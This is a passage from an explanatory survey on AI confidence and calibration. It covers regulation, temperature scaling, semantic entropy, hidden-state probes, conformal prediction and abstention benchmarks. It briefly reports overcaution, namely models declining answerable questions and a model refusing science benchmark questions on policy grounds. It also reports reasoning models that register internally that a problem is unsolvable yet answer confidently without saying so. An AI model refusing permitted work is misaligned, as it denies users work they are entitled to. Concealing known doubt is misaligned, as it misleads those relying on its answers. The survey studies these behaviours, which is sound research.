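A reliable process isn't necessarily calibrated, though. "Most of the time" describes the process as a whole and sets no threshold for how often is enough. A doctor who knows only that B is right 70% of the time can't tell which of its answers are likely to be right and which are no better than a coin toss. Durán and Formanek's theory covers when she may believe a system's results in general, but she needs calibrated confidence to decide how strongly to believe each one.

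Critics have mostly focused on the people around the system. Koskinen's *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* argues that opaque AI systems pose a problem for the widely accepted view that scientific knowledge rests on networks of trust between researchers. A scientist who can't check a colleague's result can ask the colleague to answer for it, but it is less clear who can answer for a program's result if nobody understands how the program reached it. A survey co-written by Durán covers a broader dispute about whether trust requires an "extra factor" beyond reliability, and whether people can or should trust AI systems at all.

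*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* adds that people responsible for a system have to assess whether it is trustworthy rather than assume its results are correct, because errors can have serious moral and legal consequences. Durán and Formanek would agree, since they require reasons at each stage, but they admit they can't say where the chain of reliable processes ends.

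Hurricane forecasting is especially well suited to trust based on a track record. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center now consult AI models, including one from Google DeepMind, alongside conventional ones. They find out within days whether each prediction was right, so they can build a record quickly and notice if a model gets worse. The center issues the official forecasts, so the public knows who is responsible for them.

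The center may even have relied on DeepMind's model too little. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the model predicted storm paths better than the official forecasts did, though the forecasters couldn't have been sure of that in advance. And a good average record doesn't show how far to trust the model on the next storm. Someone deciding whether to leave her home needs to know how likely the storm is to hit her town, and a model can predict paths more accurately than every other model without giving her an accurate probability.

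### What NIST and the EU ask for

Official lists of requirements for trustworthy AI include accuracy and transparency but don't mention calibration. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy systems: they are valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; explainable and interpretable; accountable and transparent; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias under control. Calibrated confidence would fit best under "valid and reliable", but NIST's separate principles for explainable AI treat a system's knowledge of its limits as part of explanation. NIST is now revising the framework.

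Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy. Their instructions must state that level and how it was measured. Systems A, B and C could all meet this disclosure requirement with the same figure, 70%, even though a clinic that believed C's confidences would be worse off.

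Article 13 covers transparency. The organisation using a system must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and the instructions must describe, where applicable, any features that help explain the output. Article 14 covers reliance. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much.

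None of the three articles mentions calibration or confidence, though Article 13 arguably implies them in some cases. If a program gives a loan applicant a 10% chance of defaulting, the bank can't interpret this properly without knowing how often such applicants default. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", which could include a Brier score. Still, a developer could plausibly read the articles as requiring only an overall accuracy figure and a guide to what the output means.

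Researchers' lists of what makes AI trustworthy are more likely to include confidence. Cresswell counts measuring uncertainty as one of five aspects of trustworthy AI, along with fairness, privacy, robustness and explainability. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives uncertainty its own chapter, separate from explainability. It also describes fairness and privacy as core parts of trustworthiness, but doesn't cover them.

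Lawmakers may leave calibration out because a law for many kinds of AI has to cover systems that don't report confidence, and some of these can be trustworthy, as the calculator example shows. But a law could still require developers to test the accuracy of any probabilities their systems give.

The EU's requirements don't apply yet. All of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the accuracy requirements, partly because the technical standards that developers need to comply were late. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, these requirements now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products already subject to other EU safety laws. Standards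 bodies could still use the technical standards to specify how developers should test the probabilities their systems output.

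## Estimating confidence from scores, samples and internal states

A language model can write a confidence figure in its answer, which is called stated confidence. Developers can also estimate confidence from the scores the model computes, from several of its answers to the same question, or from the activity inside its network. These estimates are called internal confidence, and the methods differ widely in how much data, access and computing power they need.

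### Adjusting a classifier's scores

Research published in 2005 found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class tasks. By 2017 the newest networks no longer were. Guo and colleagues compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. An old five-layer design had about the right average confidence, while a 110-layer one was more accurate but much too confident. The researchers attribute this overconfidence to training, which usually minimises the logarithmic score. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still improve that score by raising its confidence, even if its accuracy on new images doesn't justify the increase.

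Developers can correct the problem without retraining the network. Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999, turns a raw score z into a probability

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b))).

A program searches for the values of a and b that give the best logarithmic score on a set of labelled cases. The network must not have trained on these cases, because it gets almost all its training cases right and its overconfidence would hardly show on them.

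Temperature scaling divides every raw score by one adjustable number, T, before softmax, and works for any number of classes. T is the same temperature that affects how much a language model's answers vary. Suppose a network gives three classes scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1, the confidences are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 2, the scores become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidences are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The ranking of the classes is unchanged, so the network gives the same answers with the same accuracy.

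Temperature scaling can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence, though, if there are more than two classes. At T = 1, scores of 1.8, 0 and 0 give the top class a confidence of 0.75, compared with 0.73 for scores of 1, 0 and −10. At T = 2, the order reverses, with confidences of 0.55 and 0.62. Temperature scaling can therefore alter a system's AUC slightly.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that, with two classes, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b fixed at 0. Fixing b can leave a system miscalibrated. System C, for example, gave 0.99 to answers that were right 90% of the time and 0.8 to answers that were right 50% of the time. The raw scores behind those confidences are 4.60 and 1.39. Platt scaling with a = 0.68 and b = −0.95 turns them into 0.90 and 0.50, which makes C identical to the calibrated System B. Temperature scaling does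 best at a T of about 2.53, which gives 0.86 and 0.63. This cuts C's ECE from 0.195 to about 0.09 but leaves C overconfident on the answers that were right half the time.

Real networks seem to have simpler faults than C. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network from 0.165 to 0.013, and finding T took a fraction of a second. Histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, reduced the ECE to 0.027, but it can change some of the network's answers. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method, combines the scores of all 100 classes using about 10,000 adjustable numbers. It overfitted the 5,000 labelled images and raised the ECE to 0.255.

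A single temperature T can't correct errors that run in opposite directions. If a program is overconfident about younger patients and underconfident about older ones, raising T lowers its confidence about both, which improves calibration for the younger patients and worsens it for the older ones.

### Several models instead of one

An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The average of their probabilities is the ensemble's confidence, and the spread shows how much they disagree. Suppose four networks all give one scan a 0.5 chance of showing cancer, while for another scan two give 0.9 and two give 0.1. The average is 0.5 for both scans, and the expected Brier score based on that average is 0.25. Based on each network's own probability, the expected score is still 0.25 for the first scan but only 0.09 for the second. The remaining 0.16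 is the variance between networks. Researchers commonly treat this variance as epistemic uncertainty, because more data of the right kind should reduce the disagreement.

The idea comes from Bayesian statistics. Ideally, a program would consider every possible setting of a network's adjustable numbers, weight each setting by how plausible the data make it, and average the predictions. This is not feasible with millions of numbers, so researchers approximate it. Variational inference learns a range for each number instead of a single value and draws from the ranges at random. Monte Carlo dropout repeats a prediction many times with one network, switching off different random parts each time. Some methods apply either technique only to the last layer, which takes less computation.

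All these methods take more computing than a single prediction. An ensemble of five models takes five times as much computing to train and run as one model. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested ensembles of up to 50 image classifiers and found that the first five gave most of the benefit. To check whether the benefit came merely from having more adjustable numbers, the paper also tested single networks with twice as many filters (the parts that detect patterns in an image). On heavily distorted images, these were no better calibrated than the original networks.

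Agreement between networks is weaker evidence than it looks because they all learn from the same data. Five classifiers trained on the 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow would probably all call a husky in snow a wolf, with almost no variance between their predictions.

### A language model's own probabilities

Training five large language models to answer one question is rarely practical, so most methods for estimating their confidence use a single model. The simplest method uses the probability the model assigns to its answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave Anthropic's models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and used the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option. The largest model, with 52 billion adjustable numbers, was well calibrated on a wide range of subjects. Calibration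 generally improved with model size and when the prompt included a few worked examples.

Lettering the options makes each one a single token, so the model can't spread its probability over several wordings of the same answer. This format also limits the method. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse. To use that option properly, a model has to judge whether any of the other options is right, not just compare them.

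Further training can also distort these probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that a version of their model trained on human ratings to be helpful and harmless looked very poorly calibrated. Such training tends to concentrate probability on whatever earns the most reward. Temperature scaling with T = 2.5 largely corrected the calibration on three different tests, though the researchers warn that more intensive training might cause distortions that temperature scaling can't correct.

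Software can score a free-text answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but the product shrinks as the answer gets longer, regardless of whether the answer is correct. Averaging per token removes this length penalty, but the average isn't the probability of any particular event.

Kadavath and colleagues avoided the problem by turning every answer into a true-or-false question. The model first writes an answer. A second prompt then gives it the question and that answer, with the instruction to judge whether the answer is true. The probability the model assigns to the option "True" is called P(True). In its simplest form, this method takes one extra run and needs no labelled data, but it was badly calibrated, with most values close to 0.5. Including 20 worked examples in the prompt improved calibration much more than AUC. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking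 about one of them also helped, mainly when the answers were short.

The model has to evaluate its own answers, and it rates its own mistakes as plausible. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written the answers. Even so, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be right than the rest, and this advantage grew with model size.

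### Ten answers to one question

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answer varies when someone repeats the question. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced it, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested it widely. The software first samples several answers, usually ten. It then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which it checks with a language model or a smaller program built for the purpose. Finally it computes

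H = −Σ p_k ln p_k,

where p_k is the share of the answers in group k. In the full version, the probabilities of the answers determine the shares. A simpler version that only counts answers performs about as well.

Suppose ten answers fall into three meanings, with six, three and one answers. The entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If all ten answers had different wordings and the software counted them as ten different answers, the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats. It would still be 2.30 if all ten were rewordings of "Paris". Grouping by meaning brings that case down to 0.

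Farquhar and colleagues compared methods on 30 combinations of models and tasks, including trivia, biomedical questions and arithmetic word problems. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.790, against 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy without grouping. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller for today's much larger models.

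The grouping step can wrongly separate answers that mean the same thing. One model answered a question about the launch of a television service with "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The software treated these as different meanings, so it marked a correct answer as doubtful. Whether the two answers differ in meaning depends on why the user is asking.

Measuring entropy in long replies takes extra steps, because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They sampled new answers to those questions and measured the entropy for each claim. This worked better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true, but it multiplied the computation needed for a method that already required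 ten answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a statistical estimate that takes less computation, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) predicts the entropy from the model's internal activations without repeated sampling.

Semantic entropy isn't a probability of being right, so 0.90 nats doesn't correspond to any particular success rate. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.629 for an entropy score used directly as confidence, compared with 0.130 for the frequency of the model's answer among repeated samples. Platt scaling substantially improved most of the signals compared, but it requires labelled cases, which semantic entropy otherwise doesn't need.

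### Errors that every sample repeats

If a model answers "Sydney" all ten times someone asks for the capital of Australia, the semantic entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers. Extra sampling cannot reveal a mistake the model keeps repeating. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary arbitrarily between attempts. They exclude mistakes that a model learned from its training data and repeats consistently.

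*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects four models' errors on trivia and science questions. It classed an error as self-consistent if 15 random samples all agreed with the model's wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low figures follow largely from the definition, because self-consistent errors have no variation while some correct answers vary a little, so the errors can look more reliable than correct answers.

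More surprisingly, methods that don't measure variation also got worse. P(True) fell to between 0.53 and 0.75 on self-consistent errors. Across models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Those models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for much larger current ones.

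Comparing different models helps more than sampling one model repeatedly. On questions where Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues gave the first model's answer to a second model and combined evidence from both models' internal states. In one test, this raised the AUC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. Some of the improvement may simply come from the second model's greater knowledge. When a 72-billion-parameter model checked a 7-billion-parameter one, the best combination used only the larger model's internal states.

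*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) treats semantic entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty because it describes random variation in one fixed model's answers. But those answers often vary because the model hasn't learned the fact, which makes the uncertainty at least partly epistemic.

### Reading a model's activations

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state, which changes from layer to layer. To build a probe for correctness, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record a hidden state for each reply and label the reply right or wrong. They train the probe to predict the label from the hidden state. The most common kind of probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability. This is Platt scaling with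 thousands of inputs instead of one. Once the probe is trained, estimating confidence takes almost no computation beyond generating the answer.

*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of input for probes on five open models and seven sets of questions. When the test and training questions came from the same set, two kinds of probe were hard to beat: simple weighted sums of raw hidden states, and probes on the model's attention patterns, which record how much each token draws on earlier ones. Most of the benefit came from the first 128 to 256 labelled answers. Probes did worse when the training labels were based on how many words an answer shared with a reference answer than when a language model judged whether the two meant the same.

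Studies disagree on how probes compare with semantic entropy. A probe in Farquhar and colleagues' comparison had an average AUC of 0.687. Tan and colleagues' probes reached 0.86 to 0.96 on varying errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones when trained and tested on the same set of questions. Part of the difference may be that Tan and colleagues used separate data to choose the best-performing layer, while Farquhar and colleagues used the final hidden state.

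A high AUC doesn't show that a probe has found an internal representation of truth. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) warns that the length of the reasoning, the form of the answer and the difficulty of the problem all predict success, so a probe could score well by detecting only these. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) tested whether hidden states contain information that isn't available from outside the model. They first trained a detector on everything else they had: the question, the answer's text and format, token probabilities, agreement between samples and stated confidence. They then added hidden states.

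The AUC rose by 0.004 or less when models had to recall code numbers from cybersecurity catalogues, and by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions. For one model, the multiple-choice gain shrank to 0.04 when the detector could also read the full response. The code-number result is weak evidence about probes in general, because for one model the code number alone predicted errors with an AUC of 0.98. But the multiple-choice results suggest that a probe's main advantage is that it takes less computation, since it needs a single run instead of repeated sampling.

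### When the cases change

Every method so far depends on some sign of correctness being as reliable for new cases as it was for old ones. Suppose a program's answers with scores of 4 and 0 are right 88% of the time, and its developers set T = 2, which correctly gives these answers a confidence of 0.88. The hospital then buys a scanner that produces blurrier images, and answers with those scores are right only 70% of the time. The confidence stays at 0.88 because it is calculated only from the scores and T, which are the same as before. Probes have the same weakness because their thousands of weights were fitted to old cases, and P(True) has it because the worked examples in its prompt come from old cases.

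Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of methods under distribution shift. They trained image classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on 16 kinds of distortion, including blur, at five strengths. They also tested a program that predicts clicks on advertisements, and text classifiers on unfamiliar topics. Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method as the shift grew. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on undistorted images but poor calibration as the distortion increased. On the advertising data, it eventually gave a worse Brier score than the unadjusted probabilities.

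Ensembles performed best in most of the tests. Networks that agree on familiar images often disagree on unfamiliar ones, which rightly lowers their average confidence. Variational inference did even better on handwritten digits, but it was difficult to get working on larger problems. No method was reliable on inputs of a completely different kind. Most of the digit classifiers were still highly confident when given images that weren't digits.

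These were small classifiers by current standards, but language models have shown the same pattern. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict, before answering, whether it would get a question right. After training only on trivia, its predictions still separated the arithmetic problems it would solve from those it wouldn't, with an AUC of 0.93. But its Brier score was 0.194, compared with 0.042 when the training also included arithmetic and other tasks. So discrimination can remain high under a shift that makes calibration much worse. On a story-completion test, the trivia-trained predictor did poorly on both. It gave nearly every question a low probability, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 0.5.

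Srey and colleagues found a similar weakness in probes. All the probes lost accuracy on a different set of questions, and they lost more when the type of task changed, for instance from trivia to multiple choice. Probes that used raw hidden states lost most of their advantage, while those that used compressed summaries, such as the ten highest token probabilities or the amount of variation between layers, kept more of their performance. More complex probes generally transferred worse than simple ones. A probe with thousands of inputs can presumably learn many quirks of one question set that don't apply to the next.

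The researchers then applied probes trained on short questions to individual claims in long texts about people, films, cities and other subjects. On average, the best probes did about as well as the best methods that need no training, including semantic entropy with five samples. But for some combinations of model and subject, they performed close to chance.

Whether a probe transfers also depends on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes on a Llama model beat always guessing the more common outcome by 18.9 percentage points on their own question sets and by 15.2 on others. Probes on Google's Gemma did better than those on Qwen on their own question sets, but on other sets both did worse on average than that simple guess. Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026)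 trained probes to predict a model's verdict on its own answers. A probe trained on logical relations between sentences had an AUC of 0.934 on trivia, while one trained on trivia had an AUC of 0.587 on logical relations.

Semantic entropy has no trained weights that can go out of date. Farquhar and colleagues found that it beat a trained probe by more when the probe's training questions came from a different source than the test questions. But it misses errors that a model repeats across samples, and any formula that converts entropy into a probability can also go out of date.

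The most direct remedy is to label some of the new cases and refit the method. Temperature scaling needs few labeled cases because it sets only one number, and Srey and colleagues' results suggest that a few hundred may be enough for a probe. Labeling is easy for trivia questions, but a hospital may wait months or years to learn which patients had cancer.

| Method | What it needs | What it computes | Where it fails |
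|---|---|---|---|
| Platt and temperature scaling | Raw scores and labelled cases | Adjusted probabilities | Can't separate answers that have the same score; goes out of date under shift |
| Ensembles and Bayesian approximations | Several networks, or many runs of one | Average probability and disagreement | Expensive; networks can share a mistake |
| Answer probabilities | Token probabilities | Probability of an option or a string | Splits probability between wordings; further training can distort it |
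| P(True) | One extra run, and ideally worked examples | Probability that the model's answer is true | The model may find its own errors plausible |
| Semantic entropy | About ten answers and a way to compare meanings | Variation in meaning | Misses errors that every sample repeats; isn't a probability |
| Probes | Hidden states and labelled answers | Probability that the answer is correct | Often transfers badly to new tasks |

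## Prediction sets and declining to answer

A user who sees a confidence of 0.7 still has to decide what to do. Designers can take over part of that decision in two ways. The system can return a set of answers that contains the right one in a chosen share of cases, or it can answer only when it is likely to be right and leave the other cases to someone else.

### How conformal prediction builds a set

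Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into sets of answers with a known error rate. The usual version, split conformal prediction, finds a threshold using labelled cases the classifier did not train on. Suppose a hospital has 99 such cases and wants its sets to miss the true diagnosis at most 10% of the time.

1. For each of the 99 cases, a program computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true diagnosis.
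2. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest. With n cases and a target error rate of α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new patient, it includes every diagnosis whose score is no higher than that value.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.72, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.28. A patient whose three possible diagnoses have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gets a set of two, while a patient with probabilities of 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04 gets a set of one. The size of the set therefore indicates how uncertain the classifier is.

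The method assumes that the 99 old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. If there are no ties, the score of the new patient's true diagnosis is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the set contains the true diagnosis.

This argument does not require the classifier's probabilities to be accurate. A bad classifier gets the same guarantee but needs larger sets to meet it. If its scores had no connection with the truth, its sets would have to include about 90% of all possible diagnoses.

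With this way of scoring, a patient with four possible diagnoses at 0.25 each gets an empty set, although the classifier is about as uncertain as it can be. Designers can avoid this by always including the most likely diagnosis, which never lowers the chance that the set contains the correct one.

### Patients the guarantee doesn't cover

The 90% is an average over patients and over the sets of 99 cases the hospital might have collected. With any one set, the true figure will typically be about three percentage points from 90%.

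As with calibration, a good average can hide a poor result for one group. If 80% of patients are older, the sets could contain the true diagnosis for 95% of older patients but only 70% of younger ones, and still average 90% overall. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to sets with only one diagnosis, so a doctor who sees a single diagnosis can't assume that it has a 90% chance of being right.

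The hospital could compute a separate threshold for each group, but Cresswell describes several drawbacks. The sets become larger on average, and each threshold depends on fewer cases. With a 10% target, a group with fewer than nine held-out cases has no usable threshold, so its sets would have to list every possible answer. People also make more accurate decisions when given smaller sets, so a group that needs larger sets benefits less, and giving every group the same guarantee can widen the gap in benefit between groups.

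The guarantee also fails under distribution shift, because the old and new cases are no longer exchangeable. If a new scanner produces blurrier images and only 80% of true diagnoses now score 0.72 or less, the sets will miss 20% of true diagnoses, twice the rate the hospital intended.

### Removing doubtful claims

A language model can give too many possible replies for a program to score them all. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) instead samples replies and adds them to a set until the set is likely enough to contain an acceptable one. A second rule rejects low-quality samples. The user still has to work out which reply is acceptable.

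*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that returns a single reply and makes it less specific. A model that is unsure which farm Abraham Lincoln was born on can still be right that he was born in Kentucky. The method splits a reply into claims, scores each one and removes those below a threshold. To set the threshold, people check the claims in replies to held-out questions, and the program finds the lowest threshold for each reply that would remove all its false claims. With 99 replies and a target error rate of 10%, it uses the 90th smallest of these thresholds. A new reply then has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims after filtering.

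They tested this on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three collections. A claim's score was the number of times it appeared in five other replies to the same question. For short biographies, the program removed about half of the claims, and the share of replies with no false claims rose from about 25% to about 80%. For mathematics problems, it removed only about 10% of the claims, and the share rose by about 15 percentage points from about 75%. Each threshold came from just 25 replies, and the share achieved had a standard deviation of about nine points across random splits of the data.

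The guarantee covers false claims but not omissions, so an empty reply satisfies it. It also depends on what counts as false. For example, Mohri and Hashimoto accepted subjective claims but rejected claims they couldn't verify.

Removing claims separately works badly for reasoning, where a later step may make no sense without an earlier one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this by mapping which claims depend on which, so that the remaining steps still follow from one another. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the method assumes access to the true dependencies, which may not be available in practice. The filter's reliability may also vary by topic, according to *Statistical methods for assessing the factual accuracy of large language models*, Bay Area Science's announcement of a talk on newer methods. A filter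 that is 80% reliable on average could be much more reliable for presidents than for minor local politicians.

### Answering fewer questions

A system that abstains gives up some answers in return for fewer errors. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its risk is the error rate among those answers. In conformal prediction, "coverage" instead means how often the prediction set contains the true answer. In 1970, C. Chow analysed the trade-off between answering and abstaining for machines that could reject an input instead of classifying it.

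If System B answers only the half of the questions on which its confidence is 0.9, its error rate falls from 30% to 10%. System C can do as well because it ranks its answers in the same order. System A has the same confidence in every answer, so it can't use confidence to choose which half to withhold, and its expected error rate stays at 30%. How much a system can reduce its error rate by declining to answer therefore depends on its discrimination, not its calibration.

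Calibration can matter when someone chooses the threshold. A hospital that wants the system to answer only the half of cases it is most confident about needs only the ranking. If the hospital wants an error rate of 10%, it needs either calibrated confidences or a record of the system's right and wrong answers. Without a record, a hospital relying on C's confidences would expect a 1% error rate in the more confident half, when the actual rate is 10%.

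Published figures can make abstention look more skilful than it is. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, GPT-5 declined 13% of the questions in one test. It correctly answered 55.7% of all the questions and 64.3% of those it attempted. Both percentages count the same correct answers, but the second divides them by fewer questions, so a model that declined 13% of the questions at random would show a similar difference. Testing whether GPT-5 declined the questions it was more likely to get wrong would require making it answer them.

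The value of abstaining also depends on who takes over. Suppose B passes its 50 doubtful cases to a doctor who gets 80% of them right. Together they get 85 of the 100 cases right, compared with 70 for B alone. If the cases are hard for everyone and she also gets only half of them right, the total is still 70 and her time is wasted. Her average accuracy on all patients isn't enough to tell how well she will do on these cases. A system can even do better by keeping a case with confidence 0.5 that would baffle the doctor and passing on one with confidence 0.7 that she would find easy.

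### Tests of whether language models abstain

Some questions are unanswerable. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. They collected over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including questions with false premises and questions that nobody can yet answer. They tested 20 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, on a mix of these and answerable questions. They measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, and precision, the share of its abstentions that were appropriate.

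Precision was usually high, but recall was often low. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had almost the same recall. Training models to reason step by step reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics problems from which researchers had deleted necessary facts. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved but fail to say so. A prompt describing when to abstain improved recall with little loss of precision, so some failures seem to come from a habit of answering rather than an inability to spot the problem.

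A confidence threshold only partly solves this. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and found that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones but barely separated wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. The two cases need different responses, since the model can look up a drug's standard dose but has to ask the user for the dog's weight.

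Models also have trouble following a confidence threshold that a user sets. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters by telling them how confident they should be before answering. Adding an instruction to abstain made them decline more often, but the threshold's value made little difference. The results also depended on what counted as abstaining. For one model, a grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a rule that looked for explicit statements of abstention counted 1%.

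Larger and newer models still make many mistakes about when to act. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested agents on 263 pairs of tasks, and the two leading models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each passed only about 59% of the pairs.

### The cost of declining too often

A model can avoid every error by never answering. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) rescored eight models from 2024 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, giving one point for a right answer and none for abstaining. OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest when each error lost one point, and Claude 3 Sonnet scored highest when each error lost two. Claude 3 Sonnet had answered only a quarter of the questions and got 5.7% of the full set right. All eight models scored below zero under both penalties, so each would have done better by declining every question.

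*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with newer models. They were asked 6,000 difficult questions and told to answer only if confident. The score was the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and a model that always abstained would have come fourth out of 36.

That is no longer true of the best models. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must get about 12% wrong. That is more than half of the questions it doesn't get right, so its lead comes more from knowledge than from restraint. Gemini 4 Carbon gives wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it doesn't get right. The third-lowest rate, 8%, is from LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that presumably knows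 few of the answers, so a low rate doesn't show that a model is useful.

A high abstention rate doesn't show good judgement either. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science with an option to abstain. When the right answer was among the choices, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. Some abstentions may have been reasonable even when the right answer was listed, since a model that lacks the relevant information can't identify it. But the models differed far more in how often they abstained in general than in how much their abstention rose when the right answer was missing.

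A system that catches more unanswerable questions often gets fewer answerable ones right. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a test with text and images, replacing a single GPT-5 model with a sequence of GPT-5 agents raised success on unanswerable questions from 58.6% to 76.3% but lowered accuracy on answerable ones from 61.7% to 55.6%.

Passing refused questions to another model can recover most of the accuracy lost to refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused many questions in a graduate-level science test because of Anthropic's safety policies, not because it was uncertain. When the testers passed the refused questions to Claude Opus 4.8, the combined accuracy was 93%, compared with 56% when they counted refusals as failures.

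Training can also improve the trade-off. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, gave a small model a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and c for declining. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p, so declining is the better choice when p is below c. Standard training methods sometimes produced a model that always declined, because once it rarely answered, it had too few right answers to learn from. The researchers changed the training objective to keep the learning signal strong even when the model rarely answers.

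On problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, wrong answers fell from 79.1% for the model instructed to always attempt an answer to 8.9% for the model with the most cautious setting (c = 0.8). Right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If the first model did attempt every problem, the cautious one solved about 18% of them. About a third of the answers it gave were therefore still wrong, so under its own reward it should have declined more often.

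The training carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the model in its cautious setting had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.677, compared with 0.590 for a standard model of the same size. In the puzzle game Minesweeper, rewarding a model for stopping safely even raised its success rate from 67.4% to 77.4%, and reduced the share of games in which it hit a mine from 17% to 6%. Arora and colleagues suggest that cautious moves kept the model in positions where the puzzle was easier to finish.

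## How models learn to state their confidence

The easiest way to get a confidence figure from a chatbot is to ask for one. A user adds a line such as "give the probability that your answer is right", and the model writes a number or a phrase after its answer. This requires no labelled cases or access to the model's scores or activations, so it works even with commercial systems that return only text.

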